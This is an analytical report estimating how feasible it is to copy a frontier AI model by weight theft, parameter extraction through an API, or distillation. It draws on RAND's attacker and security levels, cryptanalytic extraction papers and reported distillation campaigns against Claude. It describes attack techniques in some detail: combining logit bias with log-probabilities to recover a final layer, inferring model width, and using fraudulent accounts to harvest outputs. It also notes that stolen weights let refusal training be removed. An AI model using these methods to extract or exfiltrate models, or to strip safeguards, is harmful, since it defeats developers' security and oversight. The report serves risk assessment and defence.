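# Could a Well-Resourced Actor Copy a Frontier AI Model? Estimating and Forecasting Feasibility

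## What counts as copying a model, and who might try

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Most are large language models, programs that read and write text and often handle images as well. Companies spend heavily to train them, and many then keep the finished model on their own servers and sell access to it. Customers send in text and get text back, but never hold the model itself. How likely it is that someone else might still get a copy matters to the companies, to governments that worry about misuse, and to anyone deciding how much to spend on protection. The question arises only for models that their developers keep private, since anyone can already copy a model that is publicly available to download.

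"Copy" covers several different things, though, and a good estimate for one of them can be badly wrong for another.

### Weights, tokens, logits and the API

A language model is a long calculation, and its weights are the numbers in it that training sets. The developer repeatedly runs an enormous amount of text through the calculation and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. The weights then store the model's capabilities. The developer chooses the architecture, or the layout of the calculation, before training, and it takes far less space to write down. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that supplies much of the vocabulary used here, puts the weights of a frontier model at terabytes of storage.

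Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; three words make about four tokens. From the tokens so far, the model works out a score for every token that could come next. These scores are the logits, and there are a lot of them: Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, give a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and roughly 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

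$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If only three tokens existed, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

Outside software sends requests, called queries, to the model through an API (application programming interface). The developer chooses what the API returns. Often this is only text, but some APIs have also returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Every answer depends on the model's weights and so carries a little information about them, which makes it conceivable to copy a model through its API.

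The API also lets the developer log queries, block the ones that look dangerous and close a customer's account. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests. In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, explains that anyone who obtains the weights can get around all of these controls. They can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and remove the refusals with some further training.

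An attacker who has the weights needs little else. RAND lists two further requirements, the architecture and the computing power to run the model. The attacker might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. Computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. At half a cent per thousand, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of running a stolen model, because the low price assumes suitable hardware, and terabytes of weights will not run on a laptop. A state or a large company has such hardware or can rent it.

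*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability". It contrasts this with stolen know-how, such as a better training method, which helps only an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to train its own model. Stealing know-how can be as damaging as stealing weights, or more so, but it does not produce a copy of a model.

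### Three routes to a copy

An actor who wants a copy can try three methods. Parameter extraction means inferring some or all of the weights from the model's answers to queries. Distillation means using the model's answers to train another model to respond as the original does, though its weights will differ. Weight theft means taking the weight files themselves, through intrusion, an insider or physical access to the machines.

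Parameter extraction, distillation and weight theft each require a different kind of evidence. Estimating the feasibility of parameter extraction mostly takes mathematics, to work out how much a model's answers reveal about its parameters and how many queries extraction would need. Estimates for distillation rely on experiments that measure how much one model can learn from another's output. Neither kind of evidence helps much with weight theft, whose feasibility depends on the developer's security.

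Parameter extraction and distillation are easy to confuse because many researchers call both "model extraction". *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a model extraction attack as one that aims to replicate a model's functionality, which fits distillation well. The same team's *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) counts weight recovery as one subtype of model extraction. RAND uses "model extraction" for inferring the weights and lists "model distillation" separately.

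In the language-model survey, Zhao and colleagues write that even commercial systems with billions of parameters remain vulnerable to extraction, but also that complete recovery of the parameters "remains impractical" for models of that size. These statements are compatible only if "extraction" can mean something less than complete recovery. As evidence for the vulnerability, they cite an attack in which Carlini and colleagues recovered weights from commercial models, but only those of the final layer, which cannot answer a query by itself. A claim that extraction works is therefore hard to assess without knowing what was extracted.

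### Three results

What the actor ends up with may be an exact copy, a model that behaves similarly, or partial knowledge of the inside. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, drew finer distinctions for classifiers, models that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. They ranked four goals, from the hardest to the easiest:

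- Exact extraction: the copy has the same architecture and the same value for every weight.
- Functional equivalence: the copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input, whatever its weights.
- Fidelity: the copy agrees with the original as often as possible on some stated range of inputs, mistakes included.
- Task accuracy: the copy is right as often as the original, and need not share its mistakes.

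For many kinds of network, nobody can achieve exact extraction from answers alone, because networks with different weights can give identical answers. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If a unit has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, an input of 5 becomes 10 and then 30. If the input weight is doubled to 4 and the output weight halved to 1.5, the same input becomes 20 and then 30 again. The two networks give the same answer to every query. Reordering the units within a layer, or adding a unit that never does anything, also leaves every answer unchanged. An attacker who sees only answers can therefore, at most, narrow the original down to a large family of networks that all behave identically. Carlini and colleagues met a similar limit in language models, whose final layer they recovered only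 "up to symmetries".

Any member of the family does everything the original does, so despite this limit, an assessor can reasonably count a functionally equivalent model as an exact copy, even though only weight theft produces a literal one.

Similar behavior is harder to define. Jagielski and colleagues could count how often two classifiers chose the same label, but a language model can answer one question in many acceptable ways. An assessor therefore needs another measure, such as scores on a named set of tasks, and the choice of tasks can determine whether a model counts as a copy. Fidelity also conflicts with accuracy when the original makes errors, because a faithful copy reproduces those errors.

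Partial knowledge of a model is the least valuable thing a rival can gain. Besides the final layer, Carlini and colleagues learned the width of some commercial models, which is the length of the list of numbers that the last layer receives. Width is often correlated with the total number of weights, so a rival who learns it knows something about the model's size but still has no model to run.

### Who might try

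The actor's goal determines which of these results is enough. Jagielski and colleagues separate theft, where the aim is to get an expensive product cheaply, from reconnaissance, where the aim is to study a copy to attack the original. A company after a cheaper product can settle for accuracy on the tasks its customers pay for. Someone looking for inputs that fool the original wants fidelity, because the copy's mistakes then carry over to the original.

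In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo accepted that a stolen model loses some of its value in a race between countries once newer models appear, though the theft might still give a country years of advantage. But the model remains just as useful to an actor who wants to do one terrible thing that it makes possible, even if a better model appears a few months later.

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities, listed below, by the size of the operation they mount. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted and reused these categories in 2026.

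| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but real access |
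| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100, from hacking to human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

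RAND says explicitly that the class definitions take precedence over the titles, which are only examples. The classes describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in two of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. Saying that "a state" might try therefore leaves the budget uncertain by two orders of magnitude. Each class also includes the capabilities of those below it.

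The budgets look small because they leave out earlier spending. A hundred people for a year on $10 million comes to $100,000 per person, which would barely cover salaries in many countries. The operation can use tools, a stock of unreported software flaws and listening posts nearly free because they were paid for earlier.

Companies don't fit the scale well, though RAND mentions industrial espionage under OC3. A rich company could easily find $10 million, but it has no legal cover for burglary and cannot tap a national telephone network. The scale may be misleading for distillation, where the useful resources are computing power, training data, machine-learning staff and a large number of queries. A leading AI company may well have more of these than an intelligence service. For either route through the API, it is more useful to describe the actor by those resources and by what Jagielski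 and colleagues call adversarial capabilities, meaning what the actor knows about the task, what it knows about how the developer built the model, and what the API returns.

Against the five capacities RAND sets five security levels. Each describes a system by the attackers it should withstand:

- SL1 can probably stop amateurs (OC1).
- SL2 can probably stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2).
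- SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3).
- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state-level institutions (OC4).
- SL5 is a level at which one could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest of them (OC5).

The promise is weaker at the highest levels, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Each level is defined by a result, but a company can only install measures. RAND therefore publishes a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures it expects, such as keeping weights off laptops at SL2 or running an insider-threat programme at SL3. A company could take every measure listed for SL3 and still lose its weights to a criminal gang, and RAND warns that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

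### Making "can it be stolen?" answerable

Two experts who agree on every fact can still give opposite answers to "can a frontier model be stolen?" if one is thinking of a spy agency's best team attacking an ordinary company and the other of a hacker attacking a locked-down data centre. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues avoid this by asking what it would take to protect a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. To be answerable, a question about feasibility must likewise specify the target, the actor, the defence, the test of success and the date.

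RAND's ratings of attack methods show how much a feasibility estimate depends on these choices. RAND asked experts how feasible each method was at the time for the most capable kind of actor within a class, in a single operation against an average technology company with only the SL1 benchmark in place. An attack counted as a success if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if many further steps remained. Those terms are sensible for comparing methods, but a high rating does not mean that the same actor would probably get the weights out of a well-defended AI company.

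Take the claim "a foreign state could steal a frontier model".

In this report, the target is the complete weights of the most capable model that a particular developer sells access to on 1 January 2027. The definition is this specific because "a frontier model" might mean the newest system or last year's, and stealing one might mean taking its weights or source code, or building a good imitation.

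This report defines the actor as one OC4 operation rather than "a foreign state", because the chance that a state succeeds depends on how many operations it runs. If each operation had a 5 percent chance and 20 tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. RAND attaches the same caveat to its ratings.

The question should specify the defence as a list of measures, such as everything in the SL3 benchmark, in working order. If it specified "SL4 security" instead, it would largely answer itself, since a system at SL4 can by definition probably stop most OC4 operations. The main uncertainty would then be whether the developer's system deserved the label.

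For the test of success, let the operation hold all the weights on machines outside the developer's control and be able to run them, so that the same prompts produce the same logits apart from rounding. The date can be the end of 2027. The claim has now become:

*A developer has every measure in RAND's SL3 benchmark in working order. If one OC4 operation sets out on 1 January 2027 to obtain the complete weights of the developer's most capable commercial model, how likely is it to have them running on machines outside the developer's control by 31 December 2027?*

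Experts may still disagree about the number, but they will be answering the same question. The wording also determines what the estimate covers. "If one operation sets out" excludes whether any state would try, which RAND's ratings partly include because they count the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk. If the test became "a model that scores within five points of the original on a named set of programming tasks", the question would be about distillation. Most of the SL3 measures would then be irrelevant, because they protect files, buildings and staff. How closely the developer monitors and limits queries would still matter.

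Even if a question about model theft has a definite answer, outsiders may never learn it. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An assessor who wants to check an estimate against later events should therefore also decide in advance what would count as evidence of the theft and who would be in a position to see it.

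## Judging whether weights can be inferred from a model's answers

In parameter extraction, an outsider treats a model's answers as equations and solves for its weights. This works perfectly for some simple models. By December 2026, after ten years of work on extending the method, researchers had recovered one layer from each of several deployed language models and, in the laboratory, whole networks of about a million weights. A frontier model may have a million times as many. An assessor has to judge whether a model's answers contain enough information to recover that many weights, and whether anyone could do it in practice.

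### Simple models and small networks

The easiest case is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Anyone who sees the exact probability can work back to the total, which gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. Suppose the model has a single input. If an input of 1 gives a total of 5 and an input of 2 gives a total of 8, the weight must be 3 and the constant 2. A model with $d$ inputs has $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ well-chosen answers are usually enough to find them.

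In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tried this on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained themselves as targets. Copying two logistic regressions on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and the slower attack lasted two and a half minutes. Copying two decision trees on BigML, which needed a different method, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies matched their originals on every input tested. The team then tried attacks that used only the predicted category, without the probabilities. Copies of several types of model still agreed with the originals on more than 99 percent of inputs, but the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

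Neural networks are harder because their output is not a straight-line function of the input. Most of the research deals with ReLU networks, whose units replace negative numbers with zero. Over short distances, such a network behaves like a straight line, and its slope changes only where a unit switches on or off. For example, if a unit computes $\max(0, 2x - 6)$ and passes on five times the result, the output is flat until $x$ reaches 3 and then climbs with a slope of 10. The position of the bend and the change in slope determine the unit, apart from the harmless rescaling described earlier. An attacker who knows the first layer can apply the same reasoning to the second, and so on.

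Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated inferring weights from a model's answers as a codebreaking problem. The number of queries their attack needed was polynomial, meaning it grew only as a fixed power of the network's size, but the computing time grew exponentially with the number of units. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, reduced the computing time to polynomial too. They demonstrated their method on a network that classifies small photographs, with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights.

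Cryptanalysts study neural networks partly because networks resemble ciphers, which also alternate linear and non-linear steps. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) point out in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that networks are easier to attack because a small enough change to a ReLU network's input changes the output in proportion, whereas ciphers are designed so that even the smallest change scrambles the output.

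These attacks relied on exact logits, which few services provide. The first attack to use only labels, such as "dog" or "car", took exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) then described one that took polynomial time. Ito and colleagues found that its main assumption becomes less realistic as networks get deeper. The attack has to observe each unit switching, but some units in the trained networks they examined were on almost all the time. The number of queries needed to see such a unit switch off grows exponentially with depth, and if a unit never switches off, the attack fails however many queries it makes. Their remedy produces a network that matches the original's outputs only while those units stay on, which is nearly always.

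Labels also cannot determine the logits. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) notes that multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes no label. Doubling the logits in the earlier three-token example leaves the same token on top but changes the probabilities from 67, 24 and 9 percent to about 87, 12 and 2 percent. That difference would matter in a copy of a language model, because the software often picks each token at random according to the probabilities.

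### One layer of a deployed model

Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks did not carry over to commercial language models:

- Customers send tokens, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount and watch for a bend.
- The models use other functions in place of ReLU.
- They contain parts that the attacks could not handle, such as attention, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens.
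- They are orders of magnitude larger.
- Their APIs return numbers of limited precision.

The team therefore left the input side alone and began with the last layer. That layer receives a list of numbers, $g$, whose length $h$ is the model's width, and multiplies it by a table of weights, $W$, to get one logit for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = W g$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. An answer therefore contains 32,000 numbers, but at most 8,192 of them can vary independently, and those determine the rest.

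Suppose a miniature model has a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its final layer takes two numbers and uses the first as the first logit, the second as the second logit, and their sum as the third. Different prompts give different logits, but the third is always the sum of the other two, so every answer lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who collects enough answers will notice that they fill only two dimensions, which reveals the model's width. The tilt of the plane then gives the final layer, except for the pair of axes the model uses within the plane, which the answers don't reveal. This symmetry limited the team's recovery, and in a real model it leaves an $h \times h$ table of numbers unknown.

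Carlini and colleagues checked the reasoning on six open models whose widths were public. For five of them, the inferred width was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, they inferred a width of 757 instead of the official 768, and found that the model actually uses only 757 dimensions.

With OpenAI's permission, they then tried the method on five models that the company was selling in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the team to withhold two of them.

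| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage, for $16 in total, and deleted the data. The other three costs are estimates because the team chose not to extract those layers. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson and colleagues (2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using queries that cost less than $1,000.

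The attack by Carlini and colleagues was the first to publicly recover exact weights from a deployed language model, and it cost under $20. But it recovered only the final layer, which is a small part of the model. For comparison, the final layer of the largest LLaMA model has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4 percent of the model's 65 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer by itself.

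The method cannot simply be extended to earlier layers, because it relies on the step from the list of $h$ numbers to the logits being linear, which puts all the answers in one flat space. The earlier steps are not linear, so their results don't lie in a flat space whose directions reveal the weights. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they saw "no obvious methodology" for getting past the one layer. An assessor can therefore infer little about the price of copying a whole model from the low price of recovering one layer. Multiplying $12 by the number of layers would not give a valid estimate, because nobody has described an attack that recovers the other layers.

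### What the providers changed

No API the team knew of returned a full list of logits. But some returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias that developers use to steer a model's wording. Customers could combine these two features to reconstruct the full list.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to the paper, a provider can remove logit bias, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse requests that use it together with log-probabilities. It can also add noise to the logits, limit the number of queries, or pad the final layer so that the model appears wider than it is. The team used padding to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide, so an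 estimate of a competitor's model size based on its API may be too large.

Most of these measures make the provider's product worse, since customers use the features and noise makes answers less accurate. Some also protect less than they appear to. Hiding the log-probabilities while keeping logit bias made the attack about ten times as expensive but did not stop it. Carlini and colleagues also expected that other settings might leak the same information, and that hiding logits completely would be difficult in the long run.

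Even so, the usual interface now reveals much less. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *JUDGESTEALER* that most language-model APIs return only free-form text. All the attacks they compare that target proprietary language models copy the model's behavior rather than its weights.

Text is a poor substitute for probabilities. An outsider who sees only the chosen tokens can estimate a probability $p$ by sending the same prompt $n$ times and counting, with a typical error of

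$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a token has a probability of 10 percent, estimating that probability by repeated sampling with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes 90,000 queries, and each further decimal place takes 100 times as many. If the API returns the probability directly, one query is enough. An estimate of whether parameters can be extracted should therefore state what the API returns, and should be updated if the provider adds a feature that changes this.

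### How far the 2026 results go

Three of the five obstacles from 2024 have since become much weaker, at least in the laboratory.

Attacks that infer a network's weights from its answers no longer require the network to use ReLU activations. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, conclude that neither smooth activation functions nor secret ones protect a network effectively. Researchers have also begun to make progress on attention. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, studied how queries can recover attention weights in a simplified setting, which they say has no immediate implications. Other teams went on to study more complicated forms of attention that year.

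The strongest result so far came on 3 December 2026. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack dozens of times. A block contains attention, a feed-forward network that processes each token's numbers separately, steps that rescale the numbers, and shortcuts that add a step's input to its output. Earlier attacks mostly handled these parts in isolation. The largest block tested had 1,049,088 weights, and recovering it took between about 268,000 and 334,000 queries, depending on the arithmetic. All 72 runs succeeded, across five sizes, two designs and four levels of numerical precision.

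An assessor should no longer count low-precision arithmetic as a barrier in itself. It had looked like one only weeks before Zheng and colleagues' work, when *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) observed that the polynomial-time attacks on ReLU networks typically relied on 64-bit arithmetic, and so did not apply to its larger image models, which ran in 16-bit. Zheng and colleagues used a different approach, and in the two 16-bit formats they tested, their copies' outputs differed from the originals' by at most 0.11 and 0.82 percent.

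The experiment was still far from an attack on a commercial model. The attacker knew the block's layout and dimensions, and the weights were random rather than trained. Most importantly, the attacker could feed any list of numbers directly into the block and read its full output. In a deployed model, each block takes its input from the block before it and passes its output to the next, and a customer sees neither. Zheng and colleagues leave several coupled blocks, the signals that mark token order, and larger blocks from trained models to future work.

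Researchers have also made some progress on depth. Zheng and colleagues describe a method for transformers with several layers, which Lin and others published in November 2026. The models were small and synthetic, the attacker received the final internal numbers for every token, and the experiments used 128-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than any commercial service uses.

The networks used in this research have hardly grown. Canales-Martínez and colleagues worked on one with about 1.2 million weights in 2023, and the block that Zheng and colleagues recovered three years later was slightly smaller. In between, researchers learned to handle much more realistic designs, which may well have been the harder problem. But nobody has shown that the methods work on networks a thousand times larger, let alone a million times, and token inputs remain as much of an obstacle as they were in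 2024.

Published work may also understate what is possible. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo argued that academics publish their attacks, while anyone who intends to use one has good reason to keep it secret. The lack of a published attack therefore doesn't prove that none exists. This concern is weaker here than for network intrusion, because a secret programme would have to be ahead of an active public field on depth, size and access at once.

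### Do the answers contain enough information?

Another argument against full extraction, the argument from information, doesn't depend on the state of the art. Nevo considers it the strongest sceptical argument. RAND's experts ranged from calling full extraction by this route trivial to calling it mathematically impossible.

Three yes-or-no answers can come out in eight ways, so they can distinguish at most eight possibilities. Similarly, $n$ bits of output can distinguish at most $2^n$ sets of weights. Nevo's example is a model with 10 trillion bits of weights, which would be 625 billion weights at 16 bits each, or 1.25 terabytes. Someone who has seen only a billion bits of output cannot determine those weights by any method, because a vast number of different models would have given the same answers.

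Nevo accepted the logic but questioned both quantities. An attacker may not need all 10 trillion bits. Models often work reasonably well after their owners round each weight from 16 bits to 4, which cuts the total to a quarter. Many frontier models are also mixtures of experts, in which only part of the model handles any given query. Nevo pictured eight separate sub-models, of which an attacker might want only one:

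$$10^{13} \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 3.125 \times 10^{11}$$

That leaves 312.5 billion bits.

Nevo said in 2024 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million daily users and that a response usually ran to thousands of bits. If each user received only one thousand-bit response a day, the service would produce 100 billion bits a day. An attacker who somehow received a tenth of that output would collect 10 billion bits a day and reach 312.5 billion in about 31 days. Without the two cuts, the attacker would need 1,000 days at the same rate.

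The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The first three rows of this table use Nevo's figures, and the last three change one or more of them for illustration.

| Assumptions | Bits needed | Useful bits a day | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 bits of every weight, a tenth of traffic | 10 trillion | 10 billion | 1,000 |
| 4 bits per weight | 2.5 trillion | 10 billion | 250 |
| 4 bits per weight, one expert of eight | 312.5 billion | 10 billion | 31 |
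| As above, with a thousandth of traffic | 312.5 billion | 100 million | 3,125 |
| 4 bits, one expert, a tenth of traffic, 1 useful bit in 32 | 312.5 billion | 312.5 million | 1,000 |
| 4 bits, all experts, a tenth of traffic, 1 useful bit in 32 | 2.5 trillion | 312.5 million | 8,000 |

#### Why enough data is not an attack

The calculation gives the minimum amount of data that could be enough under its assumptions, but it does not show that anyone could turn that data into weights. For example, a few hundred bits of matching plain and encrypted text contain enough information to determine a cipher's 128-bit key, yet nobody can compute the key from them if the cipher is good. Similarly, the 2020 attack on neural networks by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov needed a manageable number of answers but an exponential amount of computing.

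A working method also tends to need much more than the minimum. In the largest experiment by Zheng and colleagues, recovering a block with about a million weights took some 268,000 queries. Each answer was a list of 256 numbers, so the attack used about 65 numbers for every weight it recovered. Across the five block sizes of the same design, the ratio stayed between about 50 and 100. If an attack on a full model had the same overhead as the largest experiment, Nevo's 31 days would become five and a half years. There is no particular reason to think the overhead would be so low.

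Time matters because answers collected from one set of weights are of doubtful use once the developer replaces them. By the time Carlini and colleagues published, OpenAI had retired three of the five models they studied.

#### The premises that look weak

Nevo's supply figure is based on the length of the text, but text carries far fewer bits of information than it takes to store. A token four characters long takes 32 bits to store, but how much an attacker learns from it depends on how predictable it was. If the attacker's own model gave a token probability $q$, the token supplies $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is about 0.15 bits at a probability of 90 percent. Some of that information is noise, because the software picks tokens partly at random, using randomness that doesn't depend on the weights. If an average token revealed one bit about the weights, the supply would shrink by a factor of 32.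 This happens to equal the factor that Nevo gained from rounding and from taking one expert (4 × 8), so the fifth row of the table is back at 1,000 days.

The expert cut has a different problem. In most published mixture-of-experts models, the experts are sections within each layer, not separate models. A router chooses among them for each token, and all tokens share the rest of the layer, so no eighth of such a file could answer a question by itself. An attacker interested in one narrow task might still need only part of the model. Nevo cites the success of task-specific distillation as a hint that this is possible, but there is no general reason for that part to be an eighth.

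Reducing the estimate to account for rounding is sounder, but it's easy to count the reduction twice. Carlini and colleagues note that companies typically already store large production models at 4 or 8 bits per weight. If the 10 trillion bits describe a rounded model, the figure already includes most or all of the saving. Models may also have grown past 10 trillion bits. In 2026, Sun and colleagues included among their targets an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, which would take up 6.4 trillion bits at 4 bits per weight.

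Other premises instead make extraction look harder than it is. Nevo's traffic figure was meant as a minimum, since most users ask more than one question. The counting argument also assumes that every possible set of weights is equally likely to the attacker, but a real rival knows a good deal about how such models turn out. In the extreme case, someone who had the developer's training code, data and random settings could in principle reproduce the weights without sending any queries. Nobody knows how many more bits of information a leading AI company would need to determine the weights of a competitor's model, and Zhao and colleagues say in their broader survey that current theory cannot quantify the fundamental limits of extraction.

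The premise Nevo defended least is that an attacker could get a tenth of ChatGPT's traffic. Nevo conceded that this would be hard to do unnoticed. As an alternative, Nevo suggested an intruder inside the company's network who cannot reach the weights but can query the model quickly and with less monitoring. This would make it easier to collect enough answers, but feasibility would then depend largely on the intrusion, so an assessor should estimate the chance of getting that access separately and not assume it.

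#### What would change the estimate

The information argument rules out copying a whole frontier model from a modest number of text answers, at least for someone who starts with no knowledge of the weights, but it doesn't rule out copying one from an enormous number. Nevo's broader reason for caution is that cryptographers have broken functions that experts designed specifically to hide a secret, including the one that protected early mobile-phone SIM cards, and nobody designs neural networks to hide their weights. Nevo acknowledged that those secrets were far smaller than a model, which limits the comparison.

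For a model available through a text-only API, the evidence supports a very low probability of complete extraction over the next year or so. Anyone who puts it above a few percent should be able to explain how the attacker would overcome the model's depth, its size and the restriction to token inputs. The estimate should still be above zero and should be revised over time. Zheng and colleagues disclose that AI assistants contributed substantially to their work, including the derivations and code, so the field may move faster than its first ten years suggest.

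Recovering a larger block with random weights would be a modest advance. Recovering two or more successive blocks of a trained model from token inputs and a real API's outputs would be a major advance, even if the model were small, because it would remove the obstacles that have held since 2024. If a provider began returning fuller probabilities again, that would also justify a higher estimate, even without new mathematics.

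## Judging what a rival gains by training on a model's answers

Distillation avoids most of the obstacles to parameter extraction, because the rival does not need to work out any of the original model's weights. Researchers call the original the teacher and the rival's model the student.

In the simplest version, the rival sends prompts to the teacher, collects the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until the student gives those answers a high probability. If the teacher responds to a prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

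$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the probability the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token the student assigned 9 percent adds about 2.4 to the sum, while one at 67 percent adds only 0.4. Most of the sum therefore comes from places where the student would probably have written something else.

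A developer that distils its own model can train the student on the teacher's full list of probabilities for each token, which carries more information than the text alone. An outsider usually gets only the text. Because language models learn mainly from text, the outsider can still distil the model, but less efficiently.

Few people therefore doubt that a capable company can train on a competitor's answers. They disagree about how much it gains by doing so.

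### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting answers from its model Claude to improve their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three developers generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, buying access through resellers because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

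DeepSeek collected reasoning on a wide range of tasks, while Moonshot concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools, and MiniMax on coding and the use of tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A student model trained this way learns from its own attempts as well as from the teacher's answers.

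Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued the newest model's answers and could switch models with little preparation.

OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google's threat researchers reported that such attempts had increased over the previous year. They cited one attack that sent 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini model (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

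The largest figure so far comes from a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June 2026. It accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. The count is Anthropic's own, and it became public when Reuters saw the letter and published Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). These exchanges are separate from the 16 million that Anthropic reported in February.

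| Accused | Model queried | Exchanges | Accounts | Who reports the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude | Over 150,000 | Not given | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | Claude | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Claude | Over 13 million | Not given | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | Claude | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Freifeld, from Anthropic's letter |

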